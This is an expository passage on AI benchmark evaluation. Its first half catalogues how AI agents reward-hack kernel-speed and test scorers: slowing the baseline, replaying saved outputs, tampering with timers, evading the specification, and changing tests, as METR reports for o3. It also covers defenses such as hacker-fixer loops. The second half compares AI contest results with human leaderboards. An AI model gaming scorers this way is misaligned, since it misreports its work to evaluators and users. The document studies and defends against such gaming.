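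Since a speedup is a ratio, an agent can also raise it by slowing the baseline. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gave KernelBench's reference program extra work before each timing, which made the agent's own kernel appear 93,862 times as fast as the reference.

Some attacks target the correctness test. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that skipped its work on the test inputs, and irregular functions caused errors in AlphaEvolve's numerical integrals.

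Exploits of stored state depend on the scorer running the same kernel many times. The kernel computes the answer during the correctness check, saves it and returns the saved copy during timing. In one case in *SOL-ExecBench*, the kernel used a recording of GPU commands, which a program can replay faster than it can issue the commands again. The first pass filled the output with correct values, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. The empty recording could easily have started as a programming mistake. The score is false either way, so it makes more sense to classify exploits by their effect than by the agent's intent.

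Tehrani and colleagues at Makora found six ways in which models evaded the specification. The task was to write a new kernel, but some programs called the existing library operation instead. Others called the library operation and then passed its result through a kernel that only copied it or added zero. In the remaining three types, the program ignored the new kernel's output, put the kernel in a branch that never ran, or never called it.

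None of these tricks makes a program faster than the library, but they still earned reward during training. Makora's reward for a correct kernel was σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An incorrect kernel got 0. A program that called the library and matched the baseline's speed would get σ(0.2), or 0.55. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel 43.7 percent of the time, with an average speedup of 0.73, so an honest attempt would earn about 0.21 on average.

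### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language-model agents that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

People outside the company soon tested the published kernels and posted very different results on the social network X. One user measured a threefold slowdown. Others examined the evaluation code and found that kernels could pass the correctness check without doing the full calculation.

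Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologized and said it would revise the paper. Gao and colleagues mention an exploit of this kind on KernelBench. The kernel computes nothing, but it is given a block of memory that still holds the reference program's answer, so the scorer compares that answer with itself.

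Outsiders could find the flaw because they could run the kernels. If the company had published only a table of speedups, they would have had little evidence of a flaw besides the size of the speedups. In September 2025, several of the company's researchers published a stricter method for testing kernels.

### How often agents exploit scorers

NVIDIA counted exploits while its agents were optimizing the SOL-ExecBench problems. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of roughly 4,060.

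| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced numerical precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning saved output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

These figures cover only the exploits that the checks detected. They also count submissions rather than problems, and an agent may submit many kernels for one problem. If each submission independently had a 14.5 percent chance of containing an exploit, ten submissions would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one. An unprotected scorer that kept the fastest of the ten could therefore report false results for far more than 14.5 percent of problems.

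Rates can differ widely between benchmarks, even for the same model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scorer in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench, where models optimize research code. On one RE-Bench task, o3 exploited the scorer in every run.

METR suggests that o3 exploited RE-Bench more often because it could see the whole scoring function there. That made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to the option of doing so. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and the scaffolds differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the scorer. METR noticed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, which changed tests or scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scorer used to check their work.

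These models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from their rates. But the rates do show how much cheating can depend on the setup, as does a small replication published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety. A participant in a one-week project gave o3 the RE-Bench task of speeding up a training program. o3 cheated in all ten runs, according to a language model that reviewed them. Telling o3 explicitly that it had to train the model and couldn't copy the reference model made no difference. Adding a sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the count to three in ten. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one model on one task.

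In a later audit, Zhong and colleagues told three 2026 models to pass the tests for 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving the tasks. The models could not see the tests' code, but at least one of them succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. These benchmarks mostly use pass-or-fail tests, so objective functions aren't the only scorers with this weakness. The audit doesn't show how often the models would cheat without the instruction.

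### When reduced precision is cheating

The most common exploit in NVIDIA's count is reducing numerical precision. A kernel can round 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, calculate with them and convert the result back, which lets it move less data and use faster circuits. *SOL-ExecBench* groups this with tampering with the timer, but it is the hardest exploit to classify because engineers often reduce precision deliberately and a user may welcome the extra speed.

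NVIDIA allows it if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. For most problems, the tolerance comes from running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, finding how much error must be allowed, and adding a 25 percent margin to the absolute limit. Whether a kernel counts as a legitimate optimization therefore depends on that limit, which other benchmarks set differently.

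CANN Bench requires an average relative error below 0.012 percent for 32-bit numbers and below 0.78 percent for the 16-bit format BF16. The largest error in an output can normally be up to ten times the limit for the average. TF32, the faster mode for 32-bit multiplication on NVIDIA chips, can change each input by about 0.05 percent, so a kernel that rounds this much would probably fail the 32-bit test. In KernelBench-Verified, by contrast, the baseline uses TF32.

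Makora's scorer allows an absolute error of 0.001 in every output, whatever its size. A kernel can therefore be off by 10 percent when the correct value is 0.01, but by only 0.0001 percent when it is 1,000. A model trained on this scorer could learn to cut precision wherever the outputs are small.

Near zero, a harmless rounding difference can produce a very large relative error. Gao and colleagues handle these values separately by running the reference program on a CPU at the same precision and allowing the new kernel up to twice as many errors as that run. A task's author can also relax the tolerance if every correct program would lose precision. The results record the relaxed limit so that readers can distinguish such a pass from a strict one.

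Even a carefully chosen limit for a single kernel may not be enough. RealisticTritonBench (Huang et al.) describes an AI-written kernel that passed every unit test but lowered a language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The kernel split a long sum into parts and added them in whatever order the GPU finished them. Because of rounding, the order can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding the two fours first would give 1,010.

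The kernel also rounded its results to the output's number format, while the original always rounded them to BF16. With a more precise output format, the new values could be closer to the exact answer, but their difference from the original still accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens. The acceptable error therefore depends on which model uses the kernel, and the kernel's author may not know that in advance.

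The fairest approach is to state the tolerance and permitted number formats before the contest. A kernel that meets these requirements on all permitted inputs is then a legitimate optimization, however low its precision, while a kernel that passes only because the test inputs don't expose its errors is an exploit. If the rules don't specify precision, evaluators should report lower-precision kernels separately rather than call them cheating, because the contestants were never told that low precision was forbidden.

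### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

Evaluators must decide how to count the exploits they find. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 legitimate successes, 30 failures and 30 successes by cheating. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

METR's June 2026 estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed much more. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

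A time horizon can be this sensitive because it is the task length at which the success rate curve crosses 50 percent. If the curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks changes the time horizon a lot.

Treating cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating probably overstates its ability, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Treating them as failures is the safest choice for a claim about what a model can do for a user, but a report should also give the results of the other two methods when they differ this much.

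The same choice affects average speedups. Suppose nine valid kernels each have a speedup of 1.2 and the tenth kernel has a false speedup of 100. The geometric mean is 1.87 with the false result, 1.20 without it, and 1.18 if the evaluator assumes that a user would keep the original program for the tenth task, which gives it a speedup of 1.

### What defenses cost

Isolation makes it harder for a submission to tamper with the scorer. NVIDIA runs each submission in a separate process, checks that the timing functions haven't changed, and gives every timed run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses. It also bans extra streams. This prevents submissions from using them to hide work, but also from using them legitimately to run operations in parallel. *SOL-ExecBench* acknowledges that contestants may therefore be unable to fully reproduce the baseline. NVIDIA's choice of memory manager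 can also put programs written outside PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that use more than half of the GPU's memory.

Random inputs prevent many hacks that rely on saved answers, provided the scorer changes the inputs between runs. CANN Bench has an optional second trial that draws new inputs and shifts them slightly, but its default leaderboard uses only one trial. Randomness also doesn't help if every possible input has the same exploitable property, as in the ReLU task, where all inputs were nonnegative.

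Hidden tests protect against programs that memorize the test cases. CANN Bench publishes 20 cases for each operator and keeps another 80 hidden on its server. At least half of the public cases have awkward dimensions, and the values include zeros, infinities and the largest numbers a format can hold. A kernel tuned to a few convenient inputs would probably fail some of these. But hidden cases don't stop a program that changes the clock, because that trick works on any input. Hiding cases also prevents outsiders from reproducing the full score.

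Bounds can expose impossible results, but, as with the roofline bound, they miss a false speedup that stays within the hardware's limits.

Code review can catch evasions of the specification that no timing test would reveal. Makora first runs an automatic check that follows the program from its starting point and looks for at least one custom kernel. This check finds kernels that the program never calls, but it can't reject a kernel that copies data, adds zero, has its output ignored or sits in a dead branch, because the program still refers to it. Makora therefore also has GPT-5 review the code.

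A model can review thousands of submissions, but it may miss a new trick or reject a legitimate program that is unusual. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained machine code disguised as text, which hid the actual program from anyone reading the source. NVIDIA has people inspect every solution that might become a new baseline. Manual inspection is practical for a few hundred finalists but not for every candidate in a search.

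Evaluators can also use agents to find bad tasks before publishing a benchmark. NVIDIA ran its optimizer on every candidate problem and removed those in which agents could gain speed from an ambiguous definition. This improves the benchmark, but it can remove realistic tasks whose only fault is a poorly written description.

### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong and colleagues automated the search for flaws with three roles:

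1. A hacker tries to get a high score without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the scorer to block the exploit.
3. A solver submits an honest solution. If the new scorer rejects it, the system undoes the change.

The cycle repeats. The hacker can read the scorer's code, and fixes found on one task are available to the others. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop for about 24 hours on KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the scorer with kernels from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed published descriptions of exploits in some attacks and had to find its own exploits in others.

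| Version of the scorer | Published exploits that worked | Other attacks that worked | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two rules | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle row shows how overly strict rules can make a benchmark reject honest work. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom kernels, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking it, and the final scorer rejected every honest kernel in the test. After the researchers showed the fixer these failures, it relaxed the rules without letting the tested attacks through again. Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks also fell from 61 percent to zero, and the relaxed scorer accepted 92 percent of its honest kernels.

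Access to the scorer's code and the sharing of fixes both helped. With neither, 52 percent of the published exploits still worked when the hacker gave up.

The zero success rates don't prove that the scorer is secure. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and replayed them against each version, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the new defenses. With no successes in 49 independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The hacker inside the loop was also still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

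An attack counted as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12, so a cheat that claimed a speedup of 5 would not have counted. The researchers chose 12 instead of 10 because a few kernels that used TF32 had speedups between 10 and 12 that they considered arguably legitimate.

The loop worked less well on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The success rate fell from 50 to 39 percent for published exploits and from 39 to 17 percent for other attacks, but the share of honest attempts accepted also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. On a task about repairing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that also rejected valid repairs using a slightly different objective. KernelBench is easier to protect because all its tasks share one scorer, so a single fix covers them all.

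### Measuring the whole system

RealisticTritonBench makes many exploits pointless by running each kernel inside the software that would use it. A separate program sends requests to a language model and measures how long the answers take, so work on a hidden stream either adds to the measured time or finishes too late and corrupts the answer. Saved results soon become wrong because the inputs keep changing. The kernel also can't easily alter the timer, which runs in another process. Huang and colleagues infer this protection from the benchmark's design, and their claim would be more convincing if agents had tried to get around it.

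On average, 43 percent of the AI-written programs passed all unit tests, but only 19 percent also preserved the model's accuracy and kept at least 98 percent of the original speed. The benchmark also catches honest mistakes, so the gap between these figures is not the rate of cheating.

The main drawback of timing the whole program is that small improvements are harder to detect. Huang and colleagues' timings varied by about 1 percent between runs, which could hide the gain from speeding up a kernel that takes only 2 percent of the total running time. That gain would be easy to detect in a test of the kernel alone. Setting up the tasks is also laborious. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 code changes by hand to get 31 tasks.

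An evaluator can combine the two methods by using fast kernel tests during the search and testing only the finalists in the full system. This keeps most of the simple scorer's speed. But if the search has used all its time refining an exploit, the final test can only reject the result, not produce the legitimate kernel that the search might otherwise have found.

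## Placing AI results on human leaderboards

Once evaluators have ruled out cheating, they often explain a score by giving the place it would have earned among people. Most readers can understand second place at a world final more easily than a score of 1.65 trillion points.

An AI system can get a place on a human leaderboard in two ways. In a live entry, it works on a new problem at the same time as the human contestants. In a later insertion, an evaluator runs it on an old problem and finds where its score would have fallen in the final standings.

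Adding an AI system's score to the leaderboard of a finished contest is easy to do and repeat, so ALE-Bench can test a new model on 40 contests as soon as it comes out. But the people on those leaderboards stopped working when their contests ended, and the AI system can use methods that didn't exist when they competed. Entering a live contest avoids both issues but gives only one result on one problem.

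### How AtCoder turns a rank into a performance

Tenth place among 1,000 experts is a better result than first place among 20 beginners. AtCoder therefore converts each rank into a number called performance, which ALE-Bench also reports. Imajuku and colleagues compare the method to Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to estimate how often one player will beat another.

AtCoder gives every contestant a strength A, based on earlier contests. The performance X for rank r is the solution of:

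sum over all contestants of 1 / (1 + 6^((X − A) / 400)) = r − 0.5

Each term is the estimated chance that one contestant finishes ahead of somebody with performance X. The chance is 1/2 if the two are equally strong, 1/7 if X is 400 points higher, and 1/37 if it is 800 points higher. The sum of these chances is the number of people expected to finish ahead, and the formula solves for the X at which that number fits the actual rank.

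In the simplest case, 1,000 contestants all have a strength of 1,200:

| Rank | Performance |
|---|---|
| 900 | 711 |
| 500 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 1,692 |
| 10 | 2,237 |
| 2 | 2,651 |
| 1 | 2,897 |

Real contests include much stronger people, so their winners usually get more than 2,897. The contest score affects the performance only through the rank, so the winner in this example gets 2,897 whether the lead is one point or a million.

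Gaining one place also adds far more points at the top. Moving from second to first adds 246, while moving from 501st to 500th adds less than one.

### Why ratings reward the best results

A rating combines a person's performances over many contests. AtCoder's original formula for heuristic contests enters each performance into a list many times, subtracting 502 points the second time, 796 the third, 1,004 the fourth and so on. It sorts the list from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average, in which each number counts about 83 percent as much as the one above it. A poor result goes near the bottom of the list and can't lower the rating.

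Imajuku and colleagues explain that AtCoder designed ratings this way for human contestants. If a bad result could lower their rating, they might submit only when they expected a high rank, and would avoid risky strategies.

The effect can reverse the order of two contestants:

| Contestant | Performances in ten contests | Average performance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,500 every time | 1,500 | about 1,420 |
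| Erratic | 2,500 once, 1,300 nine times | 1,420 | about 1,650 |

Ratings also depend on the number of contests entered. Someone who performs at exactly 1,500 every time has a rating of about 1,240 after five contests and 1,500 after 40. A model tested on the full ALE-Bench enters 40 contests, while the human comparison group includes people who have entered only five. Even a model that performs the same every time therefore gets a higher rating than many people who are just as good.

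In the one-shot tests, o3-high had a rating of 1,456, slightly above the human average of 1,414, but its average performance was 1,044, compared with 1,260 for people. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini-high differed by 31 points in average performance but by 228 in rating. The rating gap is probably larger because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a performance of 1,600 on 5 percent of the problems and o4-mini-high never did.

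With a larger search budget of four hours of refinement, o4-mini-high still ranked higher by rating (top 11.8 percent of people) than by average performance (top 22.3 percent). People with a similar rating were much more consistent. They reached a performance of 1,600 in 56.2 percent of cases, while the model did so on 32.5 percent of the problems.

Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating AI systems by their average performance, along with the distribution of their results across problems. Anyone who claims that a model is "in the top 12 percent of programmers" needs to say which measure the claim is based on.

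### AI entries in old contests

*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind used FunSearch on old problems from Hash Code, a team programming contest that Google used to run. People wrote the backbone of each program, which built a solution step by step, and FunSearch evolved only the function that decided which step looked best.

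The resulting scores would have placed in the top 1 percent of every past online qualification round, and ahead of the best human team in several. But people had chosen the overall approach, which is often the hardest part of such a contest. Hash Code also gave its instances to the teams and asked for finished outputs, so a later entrant could search each instance without a time limit, while the teams had about four hours.

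ALE-Bench is closer to a real contest. It gives the AI system no human template, starts a clock when the session opens, and runs the final program on instances the system hasn't seen.

All 40 contests took place by the end of April 2025, though, so a model may have seen solutions in its training data. An evaluator can check for this contamination by comparing the model's results on contests from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the older ones, it may have learned their solutions. This check doesn't work for a model with training data from after April 2025, because the set has no newer contests to compare. AtCoder holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year, so newer problems are available, but someone has to keep adding them to the set.

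### Medals on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually keeps the answers to its private test data secret, so OpenAI's researchers built new test sets, mostly by setting aside about a tenth of the original training data. An agent trains a model on the rest and submits predictions. The scorer grades them with the competition's metric and compares the score with the original private leaderboard to see which medal, if any, the agent would have won.

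The medal rules come from Kaggle and depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

A medal is therefore easier to win in some competitions than in others. Bronze goes to the top 40 percent of teams in a competition with 200 teams, but only to the top 10 percent in one with 2,000.

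The main figure reported is usually the share of competitions in which an agent wins any medal. In *MLE-bench* (2024), Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues reported 16.9 percent for their best system, OpenAI's o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold. With eight attempts at each competition, the system won at least one medal in 34.1 percent of competitions. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (January 2026) reported 56.4 percent for ML-Master 2.0, an agent given 24 hours per competition.

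These figures can't be compared directly with AIRA2's 81.5 percent, the average share of human entries it beat. In a competition with 2,000 teams, an entry that beat 81.5 percent of the others would not win a medal.

Agents have newer tools than the people who entered the original competitions, so ML-Master 2.0's medal rate of 56 percent doesn't mean it would have won medals in 56 percent of those competitions at the time. For example, an agent attempting a 2018 image competition can start from a network published in 2023, which the original entrants couldn't do. This advantage grows each year because the tools improve while the medal thresholds stay the same.

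Agents may also have learned from the winners, who often publish their methods on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognize, and the results hardly changed. They also found no connection between how familiar a model seemed with a competition's pages and how well it scored. But these tests used models from 2024, and newer models may remember more.

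The effect of the new test data is harder to predict. Kaggle sometimes draws its private test data from a later period or another source, while the rebuilt test uses rows set aside from the training data, which resemble the rest. This can make the rebuilt test easier, because improvements may shrink on later data, as they did in the flight-delay study. But setting those rows aside leaves the agents with about a tenth less training data than the people had, which can make the task harder. A difference of 0.001 can separate two medals on a crowded leaderboard, so either effect could change the result.

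MLE-bench is much more reliable for comparing AI systems with each other than with people, because every system is scored on the same rebuilt test. A fair comparison between two systems also requires the same search budget, and the newer one may still benefit from more recent training data.

### Live contests from 2025 to 2026

Sakana AI began entering its ALE-Agent in AtCoder's ordinary heuristic contests in 2025, with special permission. It reports that the agent placed 21st among 1,000 people that May.

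The first world final with an AI entrant followed on 16 July 2025. It lasted ten hours, and the problem was "Group Commands and Wall Planning" (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI, beat 11 other people and an OpenAI model, which led for most of the day and finished second. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model ran without human help for the full ten hours.

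AtCoder published standings with and without the model. The official standings exclude it, so the next-highest human after Dębiak is the runner-up.

GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406. His total was 9.5 percent higher, but his solutions weren't necessarily 9.5 percent better. A few large instances may account for most of the lead if AtCoder added up raw scores, and the other finalists' results also affected the margin if it used relative scores. The totals alone don't show which rule applied, so his first place is a more reliable result than the percentage.

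An AI system won for the first time on 14 December 2025, in the four-hour contest AHC058. Contestants had to plan the production of machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on, over 500 steps. Sakana AI reports that the system, ALE-Agent, beat 804 people. It made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then traded places with yosupo, who finished second, and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours in.

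The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected contestants to choose an overall plan first and then refine its details. ALE-Agent's program could rebuild large parts of the plan during refinement, so it could recover from a poor early choice. It also assigned a value to machines that were not yet running. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. He still considered people better at building the first plan step by step.

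ALE-Agent's one win doesn't make it the strongest contestant. According to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), it placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests. Sakana AI calculates a rating of 2,592 for it, which would rank 66th among active users. Its typical performance may be lower still, since ratings give more weight to a contestant's best results and this one includes the win.

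The world final of July 2026 had a much clearer result. The 12 people listed in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) had ratings between 2,904 and 3,332, so even the lowest rating was more than 300 points above ALE-Agent's. Dębiak was not one of them. The finalists had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20 by 20 grid to produce 100 given levels of brightness. They could change the parts at most 200 times, so they could not practically build a new arrangement for every level.

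OpenAI's system won, though a person led briefly on the second day. 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*, an article for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, that the system scored close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

A maximum of 50 billion would fit a relative scoring rule with 50 instances worth a billion points each. If AtCoder used that rule, a score near the maximum would mean that OpenAI's system had the best solution on almost every instance, not that its solutions were nearly perfect. Under the same rule, if the raw score was an error to be minimized, the best person's error would typically have been about seven times as large as the system's.

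Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak as saying the system had "completely demolished" its human competitors. It adds that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning a programming contest against the best AI models. AI went from a narrow loss to a large win in one year, which makes the prediction plausible, though two finals are too few to establish a trend.

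### How equal the conditions were

heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) presents the 2025 final as a contest between people and a model under the same technical conditions. That is true of some conditions and not others.

According to heise online, all entrants used identical hardware from AtCoder, which makes the comparison of the submitted programs fair. But a model also needs computing power to write the programs, and none of these reports gives the amount OpenAI used.

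AtCoder made everyone wait five minutes between submissions, which allows about 120 in ten hours. It based the final ranking on each contestant's last submission, run on new inputs. The wait doesn't limit private testing, so an agent can test thousands of candidates on its own machines and submit only the best.

Parallel attempts give an AI system its largest advantage when its results are placed on a human leaderboard. AtCoder's rules describe the final as an individual competition, but a company can run many copies of a model and enter them as one contestant. In AHC058, ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, a combined rate of about 20 a minute for four hours. Nochide called the amount of trial and error an advantage that people don't have. At the 2026 final, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher told viewers of the algorithm division that the company's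 system was a model with a small scaffold for using more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access.

People also get tired. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions when he won in 2025, and he said he was "barely alive" at the end. The 2026 final ran over two days, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bans submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which gives people a chance to sleep. The published rule covers only submissions, though, so it wouldn't by itself stop an agent from searching all night.

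ALE-Agent's win in AHC058 cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 for the models. An expert charging $200 an hour would cost $800 for four hours of work, so the agent's cost was moderate by comparison. Most human contestants spend nothing beyond their time. OpenAI sponsored the finals it entered, which is a reason to prefer AtCoder's own records to the company's account, though it doesn't imply that anyone favored its system.

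A live contest largely solves the problem of prior exposure, because AtCoder writes a new problem each time. The agent and the human contestants can both draw on general knowledge, such as standard search methods, but they don't have the same tools. AtCoder bans some uses of generative AI in its ordinary contests, so the 804 people in AHC058 weren't free to run an agent of their own. The result therefore compares ALE-Agent with experts working largely without AI. An expert directing a similar agent might have beaten both.

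The choice of problem can favor either AI systems or people. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, says that ALE-Agent did especially well in short contests, where many people use similar methods and the ranking depends on how well they implement them. The one-shot results on ALE-Bench fit this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average performance of 938 on short contests and 688 on long ones, while people averaged about 1,250 on both. For the 2026 final, the organizers chose a problem meant to favor people, according to Understanding AI, but OpenAI's system still won easily. That makes its win harder to dismiss than ALE-Agent's, which came in a short contest, the format that suits agents best.

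These wins show that an AI system can produce a better program than leading experts under a contest's rules. A company that needs the best program within hours may not care how many copies of a model worked on it. The results don't show that the models learn more from each attempt than people do, or that they would win if they had the same number of attempts as people.

### What happens above first place

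As Imajuku and colleagues point out, raw scores on ALE-Bench can keep rising after AI systems overtake the best people, but AtCoder performance can't rise any further once a system reaches first place.

The polygon contest ahc039 already has this problem. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a page that collects published results, lists two AI systems above the best human score. The last column shows where each system would place if added alone to the five best human scores.

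| Entry | Raw score | Place among people |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | 1st |
| TTT-Discover | 567,057 | 1st |
| Best person in the contest | 566,997 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | 2nd |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 5th |

SimpleTES and TTT-Discover would get the same performance, although their scores differ by 446 points. TTT-Discover and ShinkaEvolve would be one place apart, which can be worth hundreds of points of performance at the top of the leaderboard. Yet TTT-Discover's score beat the best person's by only 60 points over 150 instances, or less than half a point per instance. A program that makes random choices could easily lose such a lead on a second run.

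SimpleTES used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. A system apparently doesn't need a leading model to rank above every human contestant on an old problem when it has no contest time limit.

Average performance over all 40 contests will gradually become less useful as systems improve. A system that wins 30 contests and comes 300th in the other ten can still improve a lot, and its average would show that progress. Once two systems win nearly every contest, their averages will be nearly the same. Medal rate reaches its maximum sooner, because a system that barely earns bronze in all 75 Kaggle competitions already scores 100 percent.

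Evaluators could extend the scale by having AI systems compete with each other, as developers of chess programs do. The ratings could then keep rising, but they would gradually lose their connection to human ability. A simpler option is to divide each system's raw score by the best human score on the same instances, although a 1 percent improvement may be trivial on one problem and very difficult on another.

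AtCoder keeps its problems open after a contest, so an evaluator could also record how long people take to reach an AI system's score. For the 2026 final, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's result.
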